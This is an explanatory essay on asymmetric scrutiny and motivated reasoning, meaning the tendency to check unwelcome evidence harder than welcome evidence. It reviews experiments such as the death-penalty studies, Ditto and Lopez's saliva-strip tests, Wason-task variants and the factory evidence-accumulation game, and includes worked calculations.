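# Asymmetric scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome evidence, in science and in the review of AI safety findings

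## What asymmetric scrutiny is and how it is measured

People often check a result harder when they dislike it. Someone who steps on a bathroom scale and sees a higher number than they wanted will step off and try again, in case they misread the display or leaned on one foot. When the number is good, they go and shower without checking it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert used this example in a newspaper column reprinted in *The Spice of Life* (Random House, 2006). Weighing again is sensible, but the scale can also read too low, and someone who rechecks only the bad numbers will catch only the errors that make them seem heavier.

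Asymmetric scrutiny means checking one of two findings that used the same methods harder than the other because of whether its conclusion is welcome. It is a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s. It matters whenever reviewers have a stake in what the evidence shows, as when a referee reads an attack on her own theory, a company reads a trial of its own drug, or an AI developer reads tests of whether its own model is safe.

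Whether a finding is welcome or unwelcome depends on who is reviewing it, so calling a finding "unwelcome" has no meaning unless the reviewer is named. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes an experiment in which people all read the same article, which claimed that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference.

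### Selective exposure, publication bias and fraud

Asymmetric scrutiny occurs when people judge evidence already in front of them. Choosing which evidence to look at, such as reading only the newspaper that shares one's politics, is a separate matter that psychologists call selective exposure. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report that people generally prefer agreeable information, though the strength of the preference varies considerably between studies. They also point out that a person may seek out the other side's material in order to rebut it, so both reading it and avoiding it can look like signs of bias. This makes selective exposure harder to interpret than people's judgments of evidence they already have.

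The distinction between gathering more evidence and scrutinizing existing evidence blurs in one case. Stepping back onto the scale gives a new reading and also checks the first one. It counts as scrutiny because the first result prompted it.

Publication bias affects which findings are published, and it can occur without asymmetric scrutiny. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, cites a survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists in which half had selectively reported only the studies that "worked". A researcher could do that after checking every study with equal care. Conversely, a laboratory could publish every study but check only its disappointing results for mistakes. The two problems reinforce each other, since a referee who finds more faults in unwelcome papers will keep more of them out of journals. But requiring researchers to publish every study would end publication bias without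 correcting the uneven checking.

Asymmetric scrutiny does not require dishonesty. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reserves the word "fraud" for conscious efforts to fabricate, conceal or distort evidence. He distinguishes it from advocacy, which means selecting and stressing the evidence that helps a case without hiding or inventing any. He argues that most biased handling of evidence can happen without intent. The bias may be "hot", when the person wants a certain outcome, or "cold", when ordinary mental shortcuts mislead someone who has no preference.

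Asymmetric scrutiny can occur without bad faith, as an error by Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, shows. In 2008 he co-authored a paper that reported that Democratic candidates in the United States could win more votes by moving slightly to the right on economic policy. Five years later an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, tried to replicate the work and found that Gelman had got the sign wrong on one of the variables. Gelman published a correction immediately. He told Nuzzo that coding errors often produce ridiculous results, which make you search until you find the problem, but this one produced a result that seemed perfectly reasonable. Nothing in the story suggests that he wanted that result, but the mistake lasted five years because he found it plausible.

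### Why a wish needs reasons

Kunda, a social psychologist then at Princeton, gave what has become the standard account of how preferences affect judgement. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any one conclusion more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgement to others. They then generally think harder and rely less on first impressions. Both kinds of goal affect which beliefs and rules of inference people use, but people with directional goals favour those most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

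In rough outline, she proposes that people search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want. What they want biases the search, so they find a one-sided selection. If the selection would persuade a "dispassionate observer", they accept the conclusion and feel objective, unaware that a different wish would have led them to different material. If the case is too weak, they give up the conclusion, so in her phrase they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

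One of the experiments she reviews, which she ran with Klein in 1989, shows both that motivation sways judgment and that evidence limits how far. Subjects expecting to play a history trivia game saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of questions. Those who expected to have him as a partner rated his ability higher than those who expected to play against him. Yet even his future opponents judged him better than average, because they could hardly ignore a perfect score. Instead, they played it down by rating both the role of luck in the game and the average student's ability at it higher than his future partners did.

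Kunda admits that the evidence for the biased memory search is mostly indirect. She also suspects that adding an accuracy goal to a directional one might increase bias, since a person who thinks harder can build a better justification for the conclusion they want, but nobody had seriously tested this as of 1990.

On Kunda's account, a biased reviewer can criticize a study without inventing faults, because nearly every study has real or at least arguable ones. Sound criticisms therefore do not show that the reviewer is unbiased. To judge that, a reader would have to know whether the reviewer would have raised the same points against the opposite result.

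### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

In 1991, the Cornell psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the contrast as two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they would like to be true, and "Must I believe this?" about one they would like to be false. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan explain in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* why people can answer these questions differently given the same evidence. All but the most outlandish claims have some support, so the first standard is easy to meet, while the second is very hard to meet because hardly any body of evidence is beyond criticism. For example, if a study has a large sample but a poor control group, a reader who likes its conclusion can believe it because of the sample, and a reader who dislikes it can decline to believe it because of the control group.

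They tested the idea with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. The original version shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces read E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only those two could break the rule. People tend to pick the 4, which cannot break it, and overlook the 7. About one in five gets the puzzle right.

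In the Cornell version, 44 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire that classified them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each then tested a supposed scientific hypothesis about a sample of monks and rabbis. Some students were told that everyone low in lability had died early, and others that everyone high in lability had. The students had to choose two of four cards, which read low lability, high lability, early death and late death. The right choice was the trait named in the hypothesis plus "late death", which could reveal an exception.

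The puzzle was solved by 2 out of 20 students when the hypothesis concerned the other emotional type, and by 11 out of 24 when it implied an early death for people like themselves. Most students in both conditions picked the card with the named trait, but the conditions differed in how often students thought to look for someone who had the trait and lived long anyway.

The sample is small, but the puzzle has a right answer, unlike most questions in this field. The threatened students reasoned better than the comfortable ones, without distorting anything. This suggests that asymmetric scrutiny may do harm more by letting people accept good news too easily than by making them examine bad news closely.

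### Effort, faults and ratings

Scrutiny happens mostly in people's heads, so researchers measure it indirectly. The most direct sign is effort, which includes how long a person spends on the evidence, whether they repeat a test, and how many counterarguments or alternative explanations they think of. *Motivated Thinking*, by Molden and Higgins, describes experiments by Peter Ditto and colleagues in which people spent more time examining unfavourable evidence than favourable evidence and thought of more reasons why it might be unreliable. When the experimenters gave people a second task that kept them from putting in the extra effort, their evaluations became substantially less critical. This is fairly good evidence that the effort causes the criticism rather than just accompanying it.

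Researchers also count the faults that people find. In a study by Liberman and Chaiken, people read scientific reports claiming either a strong or a weak link between caffeine and serious health risks. The women most threatened by the reports tried hardest to find flaws and identified the most weaknesses. Researchers can also count strengths, and Kunda describes an experiment with Sherman in which threatened readers listed fewer of them. Counting faults is closer to what matters in real reviewing than measuring reading time, though someone has to decide what qualifies as a fault. Fault counts are most informative when the material contains a genuine error that the experimenter knows about, because the experimenter can then tell who caught it.

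Quality ratings are the easiest measure to collect. The experimenter asks participants how well a study was conducted, or how convincing it is, and compares their ratings. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt, for example, told people that they had succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity, then showed them two studies of the test, one finding it valid and one finding it poor. People told they had succeeded rated the favourable study as better conducted, and the unfavourable study as worse conducted, than people told they had failed did.

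A rating, however, doesn't show how closely someone examined the evidence, since a low one may follow an hour's search for flaws or a glance at the conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues draw a related distinction between how much people think and how they think. A wish might make people think for longer, or it might make them apply different rules for the same length of time. For example, they might judge a politician they dislike by how politicians ought to behave, and one they like by how other politicians actually behave. A gap in ratings therefore shows that the conclusion influenced the verdict, but showing that anyone looked harder requires a measure of effort or a count of faults.

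### Same methods, opposite results

Suppose a referee finds six faults in a paper that contradicts her theory and two in a paper that supports it. She may be biased, or the first paper may be worse and her reviews fair.

The usual way around this is outcome switching, a term used by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. The experimenter writes one description of a study's methods, pairs it with opposite conclusions to make two versions, and randomly assigns each reviewer one version. Because the methods are identical in both versions, they cannot explain a difference in how reviewers rate them.

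Sherman and Kunda's caffeine experiment shows how the comparison works. Their subjects, who were heavy or light consumers of caffeine, read a detailed description of a study, which found either that caffeine hindered the progress of a serious disease (good news for heavy consumers) or that it helped the disease along (bad news for them). Write R for the average rating that a group gives to the methods. The quantity of interest is then

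[R(heavy, good) − R(heavy, bad)] − [R(light, good) − R(light, bad)]

where "good" and "bad" describe the news about caffeine. If everybody, whatever their habits, finds the bad news more plausible and rates the study a point higher for it, that point appears in both brackets and cancels. What remains is the part of the rating that depends on who is reading. With invented ratings of 7 and 5 from heavy consumers and 5 and 6 from light ones, it comes to (7 − 5) − (5 − 6), or 3 points.

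Sherman and Kunda found that threatened readers, in both groups, rated various aspects of the method as less sound, from sample size and the validity of self-reports to the prestige of the research institution. The bias lowered their ratings, but they still responded to how strong or weak each aspect was.

Without a comparison of this kind, careful thinking can be mistaken for fairness. Kunda makes this point about a large body of persuasion research in which people read arguments for an unwelcome policy, such as higher college tuition. People the policy would affect were more persuaded by strong arguments, and less persuaded by weak ones, than people it would not affect. Many researchers concluded that personal involvement makes people objective. But the policies were always unwelcome, so researchers could not tell whether the same readers would have found equally strong arguments even more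 persuasive for a policy they liked. Kunda argues that detecting a directional goal requires comparing people with opposite goals who read the same message, or people with the same goal who read messages with opposite conclusions.

Outcome switching can show that a conclusion influenced the verdict, but not which verdict was right. The heavy consumers may have been too harsh, the light consumers too lenient, or both. Tappin and colleagues also object that the switch changes more than the reader's motivation, so an effect of prior belief can be mistaken for an effect of desire.

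The design is still widely used, especially in research on politics. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues pooled 51 experiments in which more than 18,000 participants judged otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their political side. They excluded studies without matched materials because, according to UC Irvine's account of the project, matched experiments allow the strongest claim of bias. The average effect in a 2017 preprint of the analysis was a correlation of .254, which for two groups of equal size means a gap of about half a standard deviation between their ratings. An effect of that size can tip a borderline judgement but is far too small to make the evidence irrelevant. Liberals and conservatives showed almost the same bias, with correlations of .248 and .247.

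## The death-penalty studies: judging research on a question people care about

The best-known experiment on asymmetric scrutiny concerns the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. They also proposed that mixed evidence would therefore push opposing camps further apart. Later research supports the first claim much better than the second.

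### The 1979 experiment

Lord and colleagues asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they favoured capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the relevant research supported their view. They then picked 48 whose answers were strong and consistent, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents.

Each student read about two deterrence studies that the experimenters had made up. One compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. In one version of the neighbouring-states study, the researchers matched ten pairs of states by how urban they were and found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten. Critics complained that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers replied with ten new comparisons, and the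 death-penalty state had more murders in seven. A reader who wants to reject this study can object that ten pairs are few and that states differ in many ways besides how urban they are, while one who wants to accept it can point out that the result held up when the researchers repeated the comparison.

Every student saw one study that supported deterrence and one that counted against it. As in other outcome-switching designs, Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result, and they also varied which result came first. For each study, students read a card with only the result and rated how much it had changed their views. They then read the method, the criticisms and the replies, and rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was. Finally, they explained these ratings in writing and rated the change in their views again. All the scales ran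 from −8 to 8.

The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the experiment with updated materials. Their 118 participants, 50 supporters and 68 opponents, took part online in 2014. The average ratings from both experiments, as given in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (2020), were:

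| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How well conducted** | | | | |
| Study supporting deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| **How convincing** | | | | |
| Study supporting deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In 1979, supporters of the death penalty rated the study on their side 3.1 points higher for quality than the study against them, and opponents rated the study on their side 1.8 points higher. Comparing the two camps as described in the previous section therefore gives a gap of 4.9 points for quality and 5.4 for how convincing the studies were. The 2014 replication, with a very different group of people, found similar gaps of 6.1 and 6.3.

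The two groups used the scale differently, however. The Stanford students rated no study very highly, and opponents rated even the study that supported their view slightly below the midpoint for quality. The online participants gave good marks to the study they agreed with and middling marks to the other.

The experiment became famous for how the students said their views had changed. After reading only the results, supporters and opponents both reported moving slightly towards each study's conclusion. Supporters reported a shift of 0.7 points away from the death penalty after seeing the result that counted against deterrence. But after reading that study's details and criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.7 points towards the death penalty. Opponents likewise reported a shift of 0.9 points against the death penalty after reading the details of the study that supported deterrence. Once they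 had read everything, supporters reported being 1.5 points more in favour and opponents 1.7 points more opposed.

In the 2014 data, supporters of the death penalty reported almost no change in their attitude to it after seeing the unwelcome result alone. This gives little support to the idea that the result persuaded people a little and that the chance to criticize the study's details then undid the persuasion.

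### What readers do with an argument they dislike

The 1979 experiment measured readers' ratings but not their effort, and the criticisms it supplied may have prompted them to argue when they otherwise wouldn't have. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, supplied no criticisms and measured how readers evaluated the arguments.

They proposed that reading an argument automatically brings to mind what a person already believes about the issue. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the person deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it, and what they find affects how strong they judge the argument to be. If this is right, people should spend longer on arguments against their own view and produce more thoughts about them, mostly objections.

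Their first experiment used seven issues, including the death penalty, hitting children, and adoption by gay and lesbian couples. 54 University of Michigan students answered a survey of their opinions, and four to six weeks later they read one argument on each side of each issue. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, for example that the death penalty should be abolished because it creates a chance that innocent people will be sentenced to death. The students were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it. A computer recorded how long they read.

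On five of the seven issues, students with a definite opinion rated arguments against their view about half as strong as arguments for it, and they spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments. This is a stricter test than asking people to judge the quality of a study, because a reader can reasonably doubt a surprising study, but whether a conclusion follows should not depend on whether the reader likes it. The test is imperfect because such short arguments leave a lot for the reader to fill in. For example, whether a risk to innocent people is a sufficient reason to abolish the death penalty depends on what else the reader thinks is at stake.

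Students then had three minutes per issue to list whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. They listed more thoughts about conclusions they disagreed with, and the difference was statistically significant on three issues. On five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion listed significantly more objections to it than students who agreed. The predictions failed on two issues, the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. The students had reported knowing least about these, and Edwards and Smith suggest that the students were less motivated to attack the arguments.

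These results count against one part of Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. As Edwards and Smith read her, people search memory for support for their own position whichever side an argument takes, so they should spend equal time on arguments for each side and list equally many thoughts about them, but the students did neither. Because the students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, the lists show what objections people can produce to a conclusion, but not that those objections caused the low ratings. The experiments by Ditto and colleagues, in which a distracting task made people less critical, are better evidence of cause.

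In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith looked at whether strength of feeling affected how students responded to an argument. They tested 212 Brown University students on their knowledge of the death penalty and kept those with moderate knowledge. In the final sample of 85, students who disagreed with an argument for abolition listed an average of 5.2 thoughts, and those who agreed listed 3.5. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings rated the argument lower and listed more objections than students who were just as opposed but felt less strongly. Among those who agreed, students with strong feelings did not list more supporting thoughts.

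The emotional students also repeated themselves more. Students had repeated themselves in the first experiment too, where one, objecting to a ban on adoption by gay and lesbian couples, wrote that such couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then, as a separate point, that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. Anyone who measures scrutiny by counting objections should check how many are different, because a long list may reflect how strongly the reader feels more than how many faults the argument has.

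### The same pattern in political arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought Edwards and Smith's one-line arguments were too bland to provoke much bias, so they took arguments from interest groups and political parties and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. In two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, each student rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The experimenters repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and be objective, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

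Students still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger, and this pattern was clearest among those with the strongest feelings and those who knew most about politics. In the second experiment, students also listed their thoughts, and they mostly argued against the opposing side's points while accepting their own side's uncritically. Taber and Lodge expected knowledge to increase the bias because it gives people more counterarguments to draw on. Appeals to objectivity evidently did not remove the bias, and in 1984 Lord, Lepper and a new colleague tested a more specific instruction to consider the opposite result.

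Other researchers have repeatedly found the uneven ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial effect in four studies that used essays on two controversial issues. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, found the bias in 124 students who read arguments from debate websites on issues ranging from school uniforms to assisted suicide. The bias grew steadily with how extreme a student's opinion was, and it was the same whether the student read arguments from one side or both. With the 51 political experiments that Ditto, Liu and colleagues pooled, these studies make the uneven rating of evidence about as well established as anything in this field.

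### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

The evidence for polarization is weaker, partly because Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after the experiment. A student who still supports the death penalty after reading two studies may answer "more in favour" simply to express that support.

Researchers who compared people's opinions before and after they saw the evidence usually did not find polarization. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that it was real but infrequent. They also distinguished between people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who start out neutral and settle on a moderate view. The second change is better described as forming an opinion. When the online participants of 2014 were asked how their opinions had changed, supporters again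 reported moving towards the death penalty, by 2.6 points, and opponents away from it, by 3.1. Guess and Coppock got a different result when they compared the same people's opinions before and after.

Taber and Lodge agreed that the 1979 evidence was unconvincing, but they thought polarization was real and that poor measurement had hidden it. For example, someone who already chooses the most extreme answer on a scale cannot move further. They measured attitudes with six questions instead of one, before and after presenting the arguments, and reported that attitudes became more extreme, especially among students with strong views and a lot of political knowledge.

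Guess and Coppock also object that the 1979 study had no comparison group, because all the students read the same mixed evidence. Taber and Lodge's study had none either, since all their students read a balanced set of arguments. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned 686 people (a count corrected in a later erratum) to read two reports on the death penalty. Each report supported deterrence, counted against it or was inconclusive, which gave six combinations. The 118 people in the replication were those who read one report on each side. Their opinions afterwards were not significantly more spread out than those of people who read two inconclusive reports.

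Both camps also moved towards the evidence. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two supportive reports ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two opposed reports. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less. The corresponding difference was 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and neither kind of report had a statistically significant effect on opponents' attitudes. That makes sense, since someone may oppose executions for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

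Among supporters, each report against deterrence lowered belief in it by 0.36 points, while each report in favour raised it by only 0.12. Opponents also moved more in response to reports that contradicted them (0.31 points versus 0.20), though the estimates are too rough to establish that difference confidently. These shifts are compatible with the ratings, because people can call a study poor and still learn something from it. They also have more to learn from a study that contradicts them than from one that repeats what they already think.

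These are averages, and Guess and Coppock acknowledge that some individuals could still have moved the wrong way. Perhaps, too, most participants did not care enough about the death penalty to become polarized. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this by asking people which issues mattered most to them and having GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write arguments about those issues. Two experiments that mixed arguments for and against found no polarization, and in one of them people became slightly less certain. A longer but civil argument against people's views did not polarize them either. People became more extreme only when the arguments were harsh personal attacks on their position, which is not how most people encounter a scientific finding.

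Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even true polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Two people may start with different ideas about what the world would look like if the death penalty deterred murder, so one can reasonably take the same murder statistics as evidence for deterrence and the other as evidence against it.

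Bardolph and Coulson's results suggest that uneven ratings can do harm even if people rarely move away from the evidence. Their students' opinions moved towards one-sided arguments and, on average, didn't change after mixed ones. Whatever their original opinion, students moved further when they had rated the arguments highly. Those with strong convictions changed no more on issues they had read about than on issues they hadn't. A person who marks down every argument against their view may still move in the right direction, but more slowly than if they had judged both sides by the same standard.

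## The medical test: when people stop checking

In the death-penalty experiments, everyone read the same material, and the experimenters decided how much to include. Outside the laboratory, people usually decide when they have seen enough. A patient can accept a diagnosis or ask for a second opinion, and a researcher can write up a result or run the analysis again. A stopping rule is the point at which someone decides they have gathered or checked enough evidence. If people stop sooner when they like what they see, they can end up with biased beliefs even if they judge each piece of evidence fairly.

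Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in three experiments, published in 1992 as *Motivated Skepticism*. In the first, people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information, which they uncovered one card at a time. They could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, as if hoping to find something good about him. Decision Science News quotes a summary by Daniel Gilbert, who also supplied the bathroom scale example, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

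This result has an innocent explanation. Someone who believes that pleasant people tend to be clever has a reason to want more evidence before calling a pleasant person stupid. The other two experiments gave people news about their own health instead of asking them to judge a student.

### A strip that never changed colour

Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

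People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before deciding that the test had finished, and they were more likely to test the result again. They also rated the test as less accurate and, when asked, listed more recent irregularities in their lives that might have affected it.

The waiting time is the most revealing of these measures. Both groups had equal reason to keep watching, because their strips could still turn green and change the result. But the group for whom green meant bad news stopped watching sooner.

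Ditto and Lopez concluded that much self-serving judgement comes from differences in how much people think. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people search memory for reasons to believe what they want. In Ditto and Lopez's account, people need not search for reasons to believe good news, because they may accept it simply by not thinking about it for long. Bad news makes them think more, which makes them more likely to find a reason for doubt.

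### Why each step can look reasonable

Someone whose unchanged strip means that she has the deficiency might wait a little longer in case the reaction is slow, try again in case she used too little saliva, or remember that she slept badly and wonder whether that affects enzymes. None of these doubts is foolish, and a doctor might raise them too.

A man who is told that an unchanged strip means he is healthy could raise the same doubts about the test as a woman who is told it means she has a deficiency. If too little saliva can stop a strip from turning green, it can hide a deficiency in him as easily as it can make her appear deficient. An observer who watched only one of them would see nothing wrong, because she would seem careful and he would seem to have no particular reason to doubt a medical test.

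Dawson and colleagues similarly argue that it is reasonable to accept a claim when the evidence broadly fits it, and also reasonable to hold out for overwhelming evidence. American law uses both kinds of standard, which is how O. J. Simpson could be acquitted in a criminal trial and then lose a civil one. In other studies, Dawson and colleagues asked people which standard suited the question, and people openly chose the one that favored the conclusion they wanted. Those who wanted to reject the claim chose a version of "Must I believe this?", and those who wanted to accept it chose a version of "Can I believe this?". A court's standard, however, depends on the type of case, and the judge cannot change it after seeing which side it would help.

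Unequal standards can also be right when one mistake does more harm than the other. A person who hears a bang in a dark alley should probably leave before finding out whether it was a gunshot or a champagne cork. But this doesn't excuse the people in the saliva experiments. Missing a dangerous deficiency is presumably worse than worrying briefly and needlessly about one, so they had, if anything, more reason to double-check a good result than a bad one.

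### Who notices weak evidence

If people give welcome evidence less thought, they should also be slower to notice when it is weak. Ditto and colleagues tested this in 1998. In one experiment, people received an assessment of themselves from someone who had either been free to say what she liked or been given little choice. An assessment written under instruction is weak evidence of what its writer thinks. People took this into account when the assessment was unfavourable, but largely ignored it when it was favourable. As described earlier, people became less critical when a second task kept them from putting in extra effort, as we would expect if the difference comes from how much people think.

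*Motivated Reasoning* (2000) describes a similar pattern in consumers. The experimenters created a preference for a brand, then showed people a message that supported or contradicted that preference, with either strong or weak arguments. People processed the message more systematically when it contradicted their preference. Because the experimenters had created the preference, long experience with the brand cannot explain the difference.

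If a reviewer would have approved a weak study as readily as a strong one because she liked the conclusion, her approval is little evidence of the study's quality. Approval from a reviewer who wanted to reject the study is much stronger evidence.

The saliva experiments asked people to list irregularities in their lives, which may have invited them to make excuses. In *Spontaneous Skepticism* (2003), Ditto and colleagues looked at doubts that people raised without such a prompt, and found that unfavourable medical results provoked more of them than favourable ones did. The habit therefore doesn't depend on an experimenter asking for objections.

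People can also fail to be suspicious when they should be. In *Motivated Skepticism* (2022), Hagenbach and colleagues had people play games in which a sender chose what to disclose and the receiver should have interpreted the message sceptically. Receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical reading threatened their self-image than when the subject was neutral. They avoided an inference because it would have made the news bad, which is different from stopping early because the news was good.

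### The factory game

A more serious objection to the medical experiments is that most people reasonably expect not to have a dangerous deficiency, so a bad result is surprising as well as unpleasant. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that a patient may seek a second opinion after a dire diagnosis just because the disease is rare. They designed a game in which the good and bad answers would be equally likely.

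In each round, the 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then judged whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. They earned points for correct judgements and lost points for mistakes. Each participant had also "invested" in one type of factory, so they gained points when a round took place there and lost points when it took place in the other. Their judgements had no effect on the points from their investment, and the experimenters checked that they understood this. Participants therefore had a reason to hope they were in one factory, but no reason to say so unless they believed it.

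They still leaned towards the answer they hoped for. They stopped watching sooner when they concluded that they were in the good factory, and they needed a smaller share of the items to support that conclusion. They mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones and 25% of the good factories for bad ones. A second study, with 92 people, showed the same pattern.

A small calculation shows how a stopping rule can produce such a gap when the observer reads every item correctly. Suppose that 60% of a television factory's products are televisions, that the proportions are reversed in a telephone factory, and that the two factories are equally likely. Each television then multiplies the odds of being in the television factory by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each telephone divides them by 1.5. An even-handed observer might stop when either product leads by four, and would then be wrong about 16% of the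 time in both factories. Someone hoping for the television factory might instead stop when televisions lead by three or when telephones lead by five. With r = 0.4/0.6, the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers gives

chance of mistaking a telephone factory for a television factory = 1 − (1 − r³)/(1 − r⁸) ≈ 27%

chance of mistaking a television factory for a telephone factory = 1 − (1 − r⁵)/(1 − r⁸) ≈ 10%

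When televisions lead by three, the observer can be 77% sure of being in the television factory, and stopping there is not absurd. The observer is biased because they demand 88% confidence before accepting the other answer. Over many judgements, their mistakes will tend to favour the answer they prefer.

Gesiarz and colleagues analysed their participants' judgements with a more elaborate version of this idea, called a drift-diffusion model. In the model, a person's opinion moves between two boundaries as evidence comes in, and they answer when it reaches one. Desire could start the opinion nearer the good boundary, which amounts to moving that boundary closer. It could also make the opinion move faster when the evidence is favourable. The model that fitted best included both effects. The head start was very small. The average starting point was 0.512, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 1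 is the good boundary, and only 62% of participants started on the good side. The difference in speed was more consistent, appearing in 87% of them.

This complicates Ditto and Lopez's account. If people merely stopped too soon, making them look at more evidence would correct much of the bias. But if they also give more weight to favourable evidence, as Gesiarz and colleagues conclude, the bias can persist or even grow as they see more evidence. The practical effect in this game was modest, however, as verdicts for the good factory were not significantly less accurate than verdicts for the bad one.

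### When bad news is easier to believe

The lean towards good news can weaken under threat. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (Globig, Witte and colleagues, 2021), people played the factory game after some of them were told that they would later have to give a videoed speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. These people became more anxious and needed weaker evidence to conclude that they were in the bad factory. In the model, this resulted from faster accumulation of negative evidence. The speech had nothing to do with factories, so a reviewer's general alarm may affect how readily they accept bad news on an unrelated subject.

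Expectations also affect whether people accept a result. Gamp and Renner (2016), in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback*, call people's lower acceptance of high-risk results "a very robust phenomenon", found across many diseases and groups. But they also cite a study in which 44% of patients who received low estimates of their colon cancer risk still believed their risk was higher than the estimate.

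Gamp and Renner tested this with an invented illness, "Tucson Chronic Fatigue Syndrome". In their first study, 87 people filled in a questionnaire, guessed their risk, and then learned that it was 28%. After learning this, those who had guessed higher rated their risk at 4.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.6 among those who had guessed lower. Good news can therefore fail to persuade people who did not expect it, though this is not necessarily irrational, since someone who expected a higher risk might reasonably move only part of the way towards the result.

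### When the careful half is right

The saliva strips were fake, so nobody could get a better answer by checking them, but the card puzzle that Dawson and colleagues used had a correct answer that careful checking could find. In their first experiment, described earlier, students solved it far more often when the rule implied an early death for people like themselves. That experiment made the puzzle easier by telling students to choose exactly two cards. In a second experiment, 80 students could choose as many cards as they thought necessary.

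This time the rules were stereotypes that the students had suggested themselves, such as "All women are bad drivers". To test one, a student had to check a member of the group and also someone without the trait, who might turn out to be a member. The success rates were:

| Stereotype | About the student's own group | About another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% of 31 | 16% of 25 |
| Positive | 14% of 14 | 20% of 10 |

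An unpleasant rule helped students only when it was about them. A general wish to do well does not seem to help much either, since earlier researchers had found that participants offered money for the right answer were keen but mostly unsuccessful. Telling people to try to prove the rule false usually brought only modest gains.

Dawson and colleagues considered whether students simply knew more about their own group, but argued that this should have helped with positive stereotypes too. It did not, though only 24 students tested those. It is harder to rule out that students did better because they already suspected the rule was false, which is known to help people with this puzzle. A woman who drives well, for example, knows that "All women are bad drivers" is false. The early-death experiment is less open to this objection because few students can have had an opinion about emotional lability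 and lifespan.

People who are sceptical in this way can usually still be persuaded. Dawson and colleagues report that in their other studies, people who disliked a claim examined the evidence closely, then accepted the claim if the evidence was solid. A good reviewer should treat bad news this way, and asking someone who does so to check less would make them a worse reviewer.

Extra checking does harm, however, when a person stops at the first answer they like. Suppose a test detects a disease nine times out of ten and its errors are independent. A patient with the disease who takes it once has a 10% chance of false reassurance. If she repeats it after every bad result, up to three tests in all, and believes the first good one, her chance rises to 27%. Repeating the test would help her if she counted all the results.

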